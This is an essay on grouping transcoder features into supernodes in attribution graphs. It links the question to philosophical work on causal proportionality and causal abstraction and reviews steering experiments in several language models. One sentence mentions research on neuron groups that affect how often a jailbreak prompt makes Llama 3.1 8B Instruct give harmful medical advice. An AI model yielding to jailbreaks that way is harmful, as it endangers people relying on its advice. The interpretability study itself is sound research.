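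The information may also be lost earlier, when a model describes each feature from a few texts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. When the researchers measured the effect of one of the most influential features for different starting years, it promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. But the feature is most active on later years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals, so "greater than" looks like a good label if you only see those texts.

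Another feature in that graph works only for starting years from about 6 to 14 and promotes numbers between roughly 10 and 30. A "greater than" group containing both features would probably pass the text detection test, because both are active just before larger numbers in a sequence. But the name would be misleading, because neither feature compares numbers in general.

Birardi and Paulo cite a more extreme case from Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that features can get similar interpretability scores in a trained model and in one with random weights. The random model has learned nothing, so a high score alone isn't evidence of a learned mechanism. Birardi and Paulo therefore judge their own groups mainly by intervening on them.

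The features may sometimes make the mechanism hard to recover. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. If a model adds numbers by representing them on a helix, the transcoder may replace the helix with many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, and grouping those features by description is unlikely to recover it. They also point out that a single graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers usually have to compare many prompts.

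Arora and colleagues did something close to this with ADAG. They traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sorted the neurons into 256 groups by their causal roles. The graph for 18 + 24 includes a group named "sums near 42", which is active mainly when the sum is about 40 or 140, and another that is active when the sum is even. These groups are much more like steps in a calculation than "digit tokens" is. However, switching off or doubling any single group left 42 as the top answer.

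Some of ADAG's other names are less informative. The same graph has groups called "correct diverse addition" and "first operand 86", though neither number in the problem is 86. The model, the nodes and the number of prompts all differ from those in Patel and colleagues' test, so the grouping method may not be the main reason for the better result. But a group's effects on thousands of sums should show more about arithmetic than a handful of texts for each feature.

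### Searching for unknown mechanisms

An automatic pipeline would be most useful if it could find mechanisms that nobody was looking for. Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They chose passages where Gemma-2-2B's top prediction was the correct next word but had a probability of at most 80%, and excluded common words such as articles.

After the pipeline annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 read the groups and some of the feature descriptions. It rated each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting.

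One graph was for the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". The graph has groups for rivers and streams, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so they suggest that the river features reflect planning ahead. That is possible, but "North Fork" is a typical name for a branch of a river, so the river features may help the model choose "Fork" without any plan for the words after it.

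The other prompt was "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which the model continues with "Animated". Separate groups for animation, documentaries and movies suggest that the model promotes several award categories at once. This is plausible but not very surprising, because the researchers had selected prompts where the model's prediction was uncertain, and the annotating model had access to the three most likely next words when it named the groups.

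Narrowing 1,000 graphs to ten saves a lot of time, but it isn't clear how well the ratings work. There may be many interesting graphs among the other 990, and ten randomly chosen graphs might also have included two interesting ones.

The search also depends on the quality of the groups. GPT-5.4's instructions give the parallel routes for adding numbers as an example of what should get a high score. If the pipeline labels the groups in an addition graph "digit tokens" and "plus sign", GPT-5.4 is unlikely to detect those routes.

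## When is it right to treat many causes as one?

The features in each "digit tokens" group in the addition graphs share a subject, but that doesn't make the group a step in the calculation. Judging a group by its role in a mechanism requires knowing when several causes can count as one. Philosophers debated this question long before attribution graphs existed, using a pigeon as their standard example.

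### Red or scarlet?

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon called Sophie that pecks at red targets of any shade and at no other colour. If Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, we could say she did so because it was scarlet or because it was red. "Red" seems the better answer, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Yablo's explanation is that a good cause is proportional to its effect, which means it includes just enough detail to account for the effect.

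Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives Yablo's more precise version. A property C is proportional to an effect E if it passes two tests:

- **Not too specific:** if the target had had some more general property without having C, E would not have happened.
- **Not too general:** if the target had had C without some more specific property, E would still have happened.

"Red" passes both tests. "Scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target too, and "coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored a blue one. The answer depends on the bird. For a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, "scarlet" would be proportional and "red" would be too general.

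It's less clear whether the scarlet claim is false or is true but a worse explanation. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo considered it false in this case, whereas Woodward reads Yablo as not making proportionality a condition of truth. An example from the philosophers Shapiro and Sober favours the view that such claims can be true. Suppose one quantity, X, determines another, Y, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it would be odd to deny that this made Y equal 6 just because 22 would have done the same. Woodward therefore treats proportionality as a measure of how good an explanation is, which can vary by degree.

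### Explanations and interventions

Woodward is an interventionist. Interventionists hold that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is an idealised experiment that affects Y only through X. This condition is easy to satisfy. Changing the target from scarlet to blue would stop Sophie pecking, so its being scarlet and its being red both count as causes. Interventionists therefore need a further standard to choose between them.

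In 2010 Woodward proposed that a good causal claim should give accurate information about when the effect would be different, and shouldn't distinguish between states of the cause that make no difference to the effect. But Shapiro and Sober's example also counts against the second requirement, because 3 and 22 are different states of X with the same effect. Woodward later replaced the whole principle with a comparative one. Other things being equal, we should prefer the true causal claims about an effect that more fully show what it depends on. "Red" is better than "scarlet" because someone who knows only that scarlet works won't know that crimson works too.

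The revised principle permits a coarser description but doesn't require one. Suppose someone lists every possible shade and records whether Sophie pecks at it. The list gives all the information that "red" does, so Woodward counts it as equally good. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, is still inclined to think that "red" is better.

People often can't produce the detailed explanation. Woodward applies the principle only to explanations that someone can state, so knowing that one exists in principle isn't enough. For example, the physicist Richard Feynman helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave, and superconductivity presumably follows from it. But in the 1950s he said he didn't understand why superconductivity happens.

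### Conditional irrelevance

A coarse explanation can only be as good as a detailed one if the missing details don't matter. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. Suppose that a detailed state y, such as an exact shade, determines the value τ(y) of a coarse variable, such as red or not red. Changing the coarse variable must sometimes change the effect E, and so must changing the details. But once the coarse value is fixed, further changes to the details must make no difference:

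if τ(y) = τ(y′), then E(y) = E(y′)

The exact shade matters to Sophie because it determines whether the target is red. If the target is already red, changing it to another shade of red makes no difference to her.

The pressure of a gas, for example, depends on the positions and speeds of its many molecules. But for a fixed amount of gas, almost every arrangement of molecules with the same temperature and volume gives the same pressure. There are rare exceptions, so Woodward also allows weaker versions of the condition, in which it holds for nearly all the details or only over the range of values that normally occur.

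All the ways a coarse state can arise must have the same effect on the outcome being explained, though they may differ in their other effects. The exact shade of red doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks, but it would matter to someone trying to match a paint colour.

Convenience alone can't make the details irrelevant. The physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff point out that if details at every scale mattered, engineers would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Engineers can ignore quarks because of how nature works. In other cases the details do matter. Woodward thinks facts about the brain probably affect many psychological outcomes even when we already know the person's psychological state. If so, an explanation that includes both is better than a purely psychological one.

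*Autonomy generalised* develops this into an account of partial autonomy, in which the coarse facts make some details irrelevant but not others. For example, the exact mix of "Texas" features in a supernode might be irrelevant, while the layer in which they act still matters.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014) argues that interventionism can't explain why scientists choose the level of detail they do. The argument is against Woodward's 2010 principle, and it relies on the fact that interventionists let almost anything with at least two possible values be a variable.

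A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan satisfies the 2010 principle just as well as red versus not red. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so every change in the variable changes whether she pecks. Any event has a similar variable, with one value for the exact circumstances that produced the event and another for equally exact circumstances that would have prevented it.

Requiring the variable to cover every way the effect could come about would rule out scarlet versus cyan, but it is too strict. Suppose Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her brain. The best explanation of her pecking would then be that there was a red target or food or tickling or stimulation. An ecologist who explains a shortage of rabbits by an increase in foxes would have to say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak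 of rabbit influenza. People don't normally explain things this way, and such an explanation gives little idea of what actually happened.

Requiring stability, which means that the causal relationship should hold under a wide range of background conditions, doesn't rule out the long list. Each item needs its own conditions. A red target works only in the light, and food may work only if enough air is moving to carry the smell. But one can write those conditions into the variable. The result, "a red target in the light, or food with enough moving air, or …", meets every requirement so far and is even less useful than the original list.

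| Candidate cause | Meets the 2010 principle | Covers every way to get a peck | Needs no background conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, not cyan | yes | no | no |
| Red, not another colour | yes | no | no |
| Red, food, tickling or stimulation, not none of these | yes | yes | no |
| The same list with the conditions written in | yes | yes | yes |

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need to restrict which variables count. They could admit only "natural" properties, but if they have to look to the sciences to identify these, this may do little more than copy what scientists already do. They could also appeal to human interests, for instance by preferring variables that people can control. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall later proposed judging an explanation by how little information its causes contain and how robust they make the event.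 Abstract causes contain less information, so they do better when they also make the event robust.

The objection is a useful warning for anyone grouping features. If covering more ways to reach "Austin" always made a group better, the best group would contain every feature that promotes "Austin". "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital" would all be in one box, and the diagram would no longer explain how the model reaches "Austin".

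### The replies

Woodward's revised principle deals with the scarlet and cyan variable, because "red" captures facts about other colours that this variable misses. To deal with the long list, Woodward distinguishes between different values of one variable and distinct variables. A target can't be scarlet and crimson all over at the same time, so these are values of one variable, its colour. But someone can tickle Sophie whatever the colour of the target, so colour and tickling are distinct variables.

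Lumping distinct variables together hides information. If someone blindfolds Sophie, a red target will no longer make her peck, but tickling still will. A diagram with separate arrows to pecking from colour and from tickling can show this by dropping the colour arrow, but a diagram with a single arrow from "red or tickling" can't. So the lumped version does worse on the revised principle.

Blanchard replies that a reader can infer everything from "red" that they could from "scarlet, not cyan", and more, whereas the long list loses some information. If someone says that Sophie pecked because the target was red, a reader can infer that changing the colour alone would have prevented it. If they say that she pecked because of a red target or food or tickling, the reader can't infer this, because the target might have been blue and someone might have tickled her. Blanchard limits this argument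 to single events, and thinks a full list would be a perfectly good answer to the general question of why pigeons peck. An attribution graph explains a single output, so the argument for the more specific answer applies.

These replies are enough to avoid the absurd list. They don't show that a coarse explanation is better than a complete detailed one, nor does Woodward try to. Franklin-Hall also sets aside comparisons between a single causal claim and a description of the mechanism behind it, such as citing a car's accelerator pedal versus describing the engine parts that connect it to the wheels. Franklin-Hall thinks the full mechanism is always better by interventionist standards because it answers more questions. A supernode that merges "Texas" features from many layers also leaves out part of a mechanism, along with the differences between the features.

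By Woodward's distinction, two "Texas" features are distinct variables, because researchers can steer each one separately. They are more like colour and tickling than like scarlet and crimson. Distinct variables can still be merged, as when temperature summarises the speeds of different molecules. But the pigeon example alone doesn't justify merging features into a supernode. Researchers also have to check that different combinations of the features have the same effect.

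### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an example where this check fails. Researchers notice that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, and that LDL causes heart disease while HDL prevents it. The probabilities are invented:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
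|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk will be 10% or 80%, depending on which kind of cholesterol is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would give a single result that depended on how the treatment changed the two kinds of cholesterol. A different drug could give the opposite result. Observing ordinary patients wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. About 61% of people with a medium total would have heart disease, because most of them have high LDL, but no way of setting a patient's total to medium gives a risk of 61%.

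Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium total and 0.8 for a high total, whichever kind of cholesterol is responsible. Total cholesterol is now a good variable for predicting heart disease. But in their example, HDL also causes another disease, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium still has an ambiguous effect on that disease. So merging two causes can be right when explaining one effect and wrong when explaining another.

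The agreement in the revised example is also a coincidence. Spirtes and Scheines chose numbers that make the two kinds of cholesterol equally harmful, but nothing in the causal structure makes them so. Without a reason to expect two causes to have the same effect, it's safer to assume that they don't.

### The formal condition for merging

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn against replacing three variables with their sum if different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

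To state the general condition, let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. A function τ turns each state of L into a state of H, for example by adding up the two kinds of cholesterol. Another function, ω, turns each intervention on L into the matching intervention on H. In the notation of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, H is a faithful summary if

τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

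for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. Here Lᵢ is the detailed model after the intervention, and Solve gives the state that results. The left side means running the detailed model and then summarising the result. The right side means summarising the intervention first and then running the simple model. Both routes must give the same answer.

In the original cholesterol example, let i be "high HDL, low LDL" and j be "low HDL, high LDL". Both interventions correspond to "medium total" in the simple model, so the right side of the equation is the same. But the left side is a risk of 0.1 for i and 0.8 for j, so no simple model that uses only the total can satisfy the equation.

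To build such a summary, Geiger and colleagues sort the detailed variables into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each variable in the simple model and one for the variables it leaves out. Each variable in the simple model also needs a rule for computing its value from the values in its group. A supernode diagram has the groups and the omitted features but usually lacks the rule. For example, the label "Texas" doesn't specify how to combine the values of six features into one.

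The choice of interventions also matters. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier definition, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other if few enough interventions are considered. In their own definition, τ determines which interventions have a counterpart.

One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the simple model records only how many people in each group vote yes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, but fixing one vote doesn't, because the total still depends on the other 32. Similarly, changing a single "Texas" feature doesn't set the value of the whole supernode unless the researcher also fixes the other members.

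Geiger and colleagues break this kind of summary down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Calling both scarlet and crimson "red" merges values. Putting several features in a supernode merges variables, and this loses nothing if the supernode's value is still the full list of their activities. Replacing that list with one number loses information, because different lists can produce the same number. A researcher who does this is therefore making a claim about what the features do.

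Merging can also create loops, as it did with the Copenhagen and Denmark groups. Geiger and colleagues' theory covers models with loops. They also define approximate versions of the condition, which are likely to be more useful for real networks than exact ones.

### A test for supernodes

The edges of an attribution graph are linear, so the general condition leads to a simple test. The derivation below is original and unpublished, although Beckers and Halpern discuss a closely related case.

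Let S be a group of features. As before, a(s) is the activity of feature s, and w(s→t) is the frozen weight from s to a later node t. The group's total input to t is

h(t) = Σₛ a(s) · w(s→t)

Suppose a researcher wants to replace the group with one number,

z = Σₛ c(s) · a(s)

where each c(s) is a fixed constant. For this to work, z must determine the group's input to every target. Any change in the activities that leaves z the same must therefore leave every h(t) the same. Because both formulas are linear, this is possible only if each target's weights are a multiple of the constants:

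w(s→t) = c(s) · k(t)

The input to each target is then h(t) = k(t) · z. The members' outgoing weights must be proportional, so one feature may be twice as strong as another, but both must divide their influence among the targets in the same ratio.

The table uses two invented "Texas" features, each with edges to "say Austin" and "say Houston". In one version, the first feature has weights of 3 and 1 to these targets, and the second has weights of 1 and 3. In the other, both features have weights of 2 and 1. Each pair of effects lists the input to "say Austin" first and the input to "say Houston" second.

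| Activities | Total activity | Effects with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Effects with weights (2, 1) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 4 | 8, 8 | 8, 4 |
| 4, 0 | 4 | 12, 4 | 8, 4 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | 4, 12 | 8, 4 |

The total activity is 4 in every row. When both features have the same weights, the total is enough to determine their combined effect. When their weights are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the same total can favour Austin, Houston or neither, so a supernode called "Texas" with a value of 4 would be as ambiguous as a medium level of cholesterol.

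The plain total works only if the weights are equal. If they are proportional but unequal, such as (2, 1) and (4, 2), the right summary is a weighted total that counts the stronger feature twice. Proportional weights can also have opposite signs, as with (3, 1) and (−3, −1). One number is still enough, but it must be the difference between the two activities, because the features have opposite effects. So a researcher who wants the label to describe what every member promotes should also require the constants c(s) to be positive.

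A group that fails the test may just need more than one number. With weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3), the total activity and the difference between the two activities are enough:

input to "say Austin" = 2 · total + difference  
input to "say Houston" = 2 · total − difference

In general, the number of values needed is the rank of the table of weights, which is the number of independent patterns in it. The features that count characters in a line of text are similar, because their relative activations carry information that their total doesn't.

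The result also depends on the targets. If there is only one, any group passes, because the group's value can be the weighted sum that the target receives. Adding a second target can make the same group fail, and merging the two targets can make it pass again. With weights of (3, 1) and (1, 3), the combined input to "say Austin" and "say Houston" is 16 in every row of the table. Beckers and Halpern's linear example averages many causes into one variable and many effects into another. This is valid for the same reason, since every cause in the example has the same total effect. So a researcher can't tell whether a group is valid without knowing how the nodes it affects are grouped.

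Groups that span many layers will often fail the strict test. A feature in layer 4 can affect a target in layer 16, but a feature in layer 20 can't. If the early feature does affect that target, and the late feature affects anything, their weights can't be proportional. In the human-annotated Dallas graph, the "Texas" group runs from layer 4 to layer 20, and the "say a capital city" group has members in layers 16 and 17. Treating "Texas" as one number would then work only if its early features had no direct effect on those members, or if merging the targets happened to cancel the difference.

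A group can fail the test and still act like a single variable on ordinary text. If two features are always equally active, their total activation is enough to predict their effects whatever their weights, until someone changes one feature without the other. ADAG's similarity score compares the members' inputs, which should favour groups whose balance stays steady, and their outputs, which is close to checking for proportional weights. The weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, whereas proportional weights with the same sign have a similarity of 1. Real weights will rarely be exactly proportional, so a researcher would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

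The test applies to the graph, but the original model may behave differently. Experiments on the model can check this, but not if they only scale the whole group. Doubling the activities from (2, 2) to (4, 4) doubles both effects for either set of weights, so even the group that fails the test looks like a single variable. A better experiment would test whether the output changes when the total stays the same but the balance shifts, for example from (4, 0) to (0, 4).

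## Do the features in a supernode act as one variable?

Researchers have steered supernodes in several models, and the output often changes roughly as one would expect from the labels. But they nearly always change every member of a group at once. This can show that the group matters, but not that its members are interchangeable, as conditional irrelevance requires. The experiments also differ widely in how many other explanations they rule out.

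### Suppressing and replacing groups

Lindsey and colleagues tested their Dallas graph in Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing one supernode at a time. They set every feature in it to a negative multiple of its original activity, then measured the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model's answer was no longer a capital. This supports keeping "Texas" and "capital" as separate supernodes, because researchers can change one without much effect on the other.

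The method guarantees part of this agreement. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Only the effects on later features and the output can contradict the graph, and they therefore treat the output as the most important evidence.

To replace Texas with another state, the researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for other places also worked, but the researchers sometimes had to activate the features more strongly when the place wasn't a US state. They suggest these features fit less naturally into the mechanism the prompt had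 set up.

Replacing the Texas features with California features is better evidence than suppressing the Texas features, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin" but few would make it say "Sacramento". The replacement suggests that the later steps use whichever state the group represents. But the researchers replaced the whole pattern of activity, including the relative strengths of the features, so the result could be the same whether the later layers respond only to the group's total activity or to each feature separately.

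The token position at which features are changed can also matter. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line that rhymes with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had started the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at different tokens, but this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. A supernode that merges the same feature at several positions could hide this difference.

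### Switching groups off and doubling them

Patel and colleagues made gentler changes to the intermediate groups that their pipeline had found in Gemma-2-2B, such as "Germany" for the question about Munich. They set the groups to zero or to twice their normal activity. Switching a group off made the correct capital less likely, and doubling it made the capital more likely, both on prompts that the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong. A weak signal for the intermediate step may have contributed to some of the wrong answers.

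Changing these groups affects the output, but changing almost any feature in their heavily pruned graphs should do the same, because pruning keeps only the most influential features. The direction of the effect is more informative because it matches the role that the label implies.

Arora and colleagues switched off each of ADAG's groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by setting its neurons to zero. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off most groups had little effect, but three had results that fit their names:

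| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| capital city first token | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| not[southern capitals] | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. If so, the first result resembles what happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas".

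In the third result, the probability of "Austin" rises only slightly because it starts at 96.5%. Its odds rise from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, so the group was noticeably suppressing it. If ADAG had put these neurons in a group that promotes "Austin", the two effects would have partly cancelled.

The large drop to 52.7% reveals little about how the group works, because the experiment removes everything in the group, and the name suggests that it contains both the city and the state. We can't tell whether the model mainly goes through Texas or directly from Dallas to Austin. "Austin" remains the most likely answer, so other parts of the model must still carry information that favours it.

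Arora and colleagues also found groups that strongly affect how often a jailbreak prompt gets the same model to give harmful medical advice.

### Swapping one answer for another

The largest set of experiments comes from Birardi and Paulo, who ran 44,596 interventions in Gemma-2-2B on groups made by probe prompting. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they tried to replace one answer with another, but they did it for every ordered pair of items in four domains:

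| Domain | Question | Items | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | capital of the state containing a city | 50 | 2,450 |
| Books | author of the book with a character | 10 | 90 |
| Products | founder of the company that makes a product | 12 | 132 |
| Paintings | first name of a painting's artist | 10 | 90 |

For example, the model normally continues a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne with "Indianapolis". To swap Indiana for Minnesota, the researchers add −2 times each Indiana feature's original contribution to the residual stream, and 20 times each Minnesota feature's contribution. The model then begins its answer with "St", for Saint Paul. Unlike the attribution graph, this experiment lets attention change, so the graph's assumptions don't guarantee the result.

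Each question has three fields, which for US states are the city (the input), the state (the intermediate step) and the capital (the answer). A researcher can swap the groups for any one, any two or all three fields, which gives seven combinations. If a swap fails at the default strength of 20, a program tries strengths from 0.1 upwards and then searches more finely around the point where the output starts to change quickly.

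A swap counts as a success if the new answer appears in the first ten tokens the model generates. The test accepts the full answer, a first token that is part of it, or any of its main words. This lenient test might accept "Oklahoma" for "Oklahoma City". But the researchers scored the controls the same way, so the leniency shouldn't explain a large gap between the controls and the labelled groups.

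For US states, the success rate depends heavily on how much choice the researchers allow themselves:

| | Default strength | Best strength for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| All three fields | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| Best fields for each pair | 69.8% | 72.8% |

The headline result of 72.8% includes choices made after seeing which swaps worked. Using one combination for every pair at the default strength gives at most 43.6%, with the state and the capital. The choices aren't entirely arbitrary, because the same combination often works for a given target state across many source states. A researcher could perhaps learn that combination from a few swaps and apply it to the rest.

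The fields also have very different effects. These are the success rates at the default strength:

| Fields changed | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Intermediate only | 24.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Answer only | 19.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate and answer | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 1.1% |
| All three | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |

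The intermediate field is the most useful for testing a mechanism. If a researcher changes only the state and the model names the new state's capital, the later steps must be using the state. Amplifying features that promote "Austin" is a weaker test, because it should make "Austin" more likely however the model normally reaches that answer. Changing the intermediate field worked for about a quarter of the pairs of states and almost two-thirds of the pairs of books.

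Adding the input field usually lowers the rate. For books, it drops from 66.7% to 6.7% when the researchers also change the features for the character. Birardi and Paulo suggest that input features represent what the model reads, whereas the other two fields represent what it should produce. The effects of the groups aren't additive, which is a good argument for keeping the character, the book and the author in separate supernodes.

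Some successes are also not clean changes from one state to another. With the best swap for each pair of states, the new capital's score rose, the old capital's fell, and the new capital came out ahead at the first generated token in only 34.9% of pairs. About 80% of those pairs, or roughly 28% of all pairs, counted as successes. In most of the other successes, both scores presumably fell but the old capital's fell further, which would mean the intervention disrupted the model considerably while still favouring the right answer.

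### Random and influential features as controls

A large enough disturbance might change the answer regardless of what the features represent. To test this, Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets of features for each swap. Each set had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled groups and excluded features from any group related to the domain's concepts.

They also tested the most influential features, adding features from the top of the influence ranking for each side of a swap until their combined influence matched that of the labelled groups. The table gives success rates with the best strength for each pair. The rates for the labelled groups also use the best choice of fields, and those for the random control use the best of its three sets.

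| Domain | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups win clearly in the first three domains. For paintings, the comparison with influential features covered only 56 pairs, on which the labelled groups succeeded 16.1% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. (For products, the paired results only add up if that comparison covered 90 of the 132 pairs. On those, the labelled groups succeeded 50% of the time.)

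The comparison with random features is uneven because the labelled groups get seven combinations of fields and the control gets three random sets. It's fairer to compare single attempts at the default settings, where the labelled groups succeeded for 31.4% of the pairs of states and a random set for 4.6%. The 4.6% seems inconsistent with the 0.7% in the table, since the best of three sets can't do worse than an average one under the same scoring. The researchers may have scored the two results differently. But even if each set succeeded for 4.6% of pairs, the best of three would succeed for at most 13.8% at that strength, so the labelled groups would still succeed much more often.

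Neither control in the table matches the labelled groups in both size and influence. The random sets have as many features as the groups but may have less influence, while the influential sets have the same influence but fewer features. Birardi and Paulo suggest two reasons why the influential sets do so badly. The labelled groups may include many low-influence features that the answer still depends on, or the most influential features may not be very specific to the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

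The random control also shows that losing the original answer isn't good evidence that a group's label is correct, unless the researcher can also predict what replaces it. At the default settings, the random sets removed the original capital from the output in 83.4% of swaps, compared with 92.8% for the labelled groups. In the other three domains, the random sets removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. Some of this damage may come from amplifying unrelated features rather than from suppressing anything, so these results don't mean that switching off random features has the same effect.

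### Human and automatic groups

Birardi and Paulo could compare automatic groups with human ones only for Dallas, because it was the only graph in their study with a published human annotation. They used each of the other 49 states as the source and tried to change its capital to "Austin". The features they suppressed always came from the automatic groups for the source state. Only the features they amplified varied:

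| Amplified features | Average number per attempt | Sources changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
| Human groups | 4.0 | 38 of 49 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 3.4 | 0 of 49 |
| 10 most influential | 10 | 3 of 49 |
| 21 most influential | 21 | 3 of 49 |
| 100 most influential | 100 | 6 of 49 |
| 200 most influential | 200 | 1 of 49 |

The automatic and human groups do about equally well, since a difference of two states could easily be chance. But the human groups use about four features and the automatic ones almost a hundred, so many features in the automatic groups may contribute little to the swap. The human groups seem better for someone who wants a short explanation.

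Shuffling the labels is a useful control because it keeps the same pool of features and changes only which feature has which label. With shuffled labels, the swaps fail for every state. However, the shuffled sets had on average less than a third as much influence as the human groups, so the wrong labels may not be the only reason the swaps fail.

The influential sets show what labels add. For the results in the table, the researchers amplified each set as a whole. In an earlier version of the experiment, they transferred the automatic labels to these sets, which let them amplify just the features for the best combination of fields.

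| Set | One undivided block | Subsets chosen by label |
|---|---|---|
| 21 most influential | 6% | 63% |
| 100 most influential | 12% | 69% |
| 200 most influential | 2% | 82% |

Birardi and Paulo discarded the earlier version because it credited the influence ranking with an advantage that came from the labels. But that version is informative for the same reason. The sets contained enough of the right features to produce "Austin" for most states, and about 90% of the top 21 features were in the labelled groups. Yet the sets mostly failed when the researchers amplified all their features together. So it matters which features are relevant and which of those belong to the city, the state and the capital.

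Extra attempts alone probably don't explain most of the improvement. The labels allowed seven combinations instead of one, but the shuffled labels also allowed seven, and those never succeeded. Extra attempts could still explain part of the improvement, and testing random subsets of the same features would separate their effect from that of the labels.

### Differences inside a group

These controls are much better evidence for the boundaries between groups than for treating the members of a group as interchangeable. Setting a group to zero can't test interchangeability, because there is only one way for every member to be at zero. Scaling a group can't test it either, because as long as the members keep the same proportions, even a group that fails the proportional-weights test looks like a single variable.

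Some of the failed swaps suggest that the features in a supernode differ. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Vermont's capital to that of Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, but the capital is Topeka. None of the intervention strengths they tried fixed this. They suspect that the features in the "Kansas" group represent Kansas cities in general rather than Topeka.

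If so, "Kansas" is a reasonable name for the group, but the group's total isn't enough to predict the answer. A group might contain some features that help the model find the capital and others that promote any city in Kansas. Amplifying them all by the same factor would strengthen both effects, and the model could name the wrong city. On a prompt about Kansas itself, the same mixture might do no harm, because the rest of the model would also favour the capital.

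The groups for companies had a similar problem. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from the founder associated with Windows to the founder of Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, by changing only the company field. They suppressed 16 features and amplified 42. The answer should have started with "Palmer", for Palmer Luckey, but the most likely next word became "Rift", the name of an Oculus headset, with a probability of about 55%. Birardi and Paulo think the "company" groups actually represent the product's identity.

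Neither failure proves that the members of one group do different things. Every feature in the "company" group could represent the product, so that the group is consistent but has the wrong name. Renaming the group would fix that, but if its members do different things, it needs to be split. Telling these cases apart would require steering the members separately.

The graphs themselves also provide some evidence that features in a supernode differ. Probe prompting placed the same fifteen features in "Say (Austin)" for the Dallas prompt and in "Say (Sacramento)" for the Oakland prompt. These features probably help the model name a capital without determining which one. If "Say (Austin)" also contains features specific to Austin, the two kinds aren't interchangeable, because amplifying only the general features would presumably strengthen whichever capital the model already favoured.

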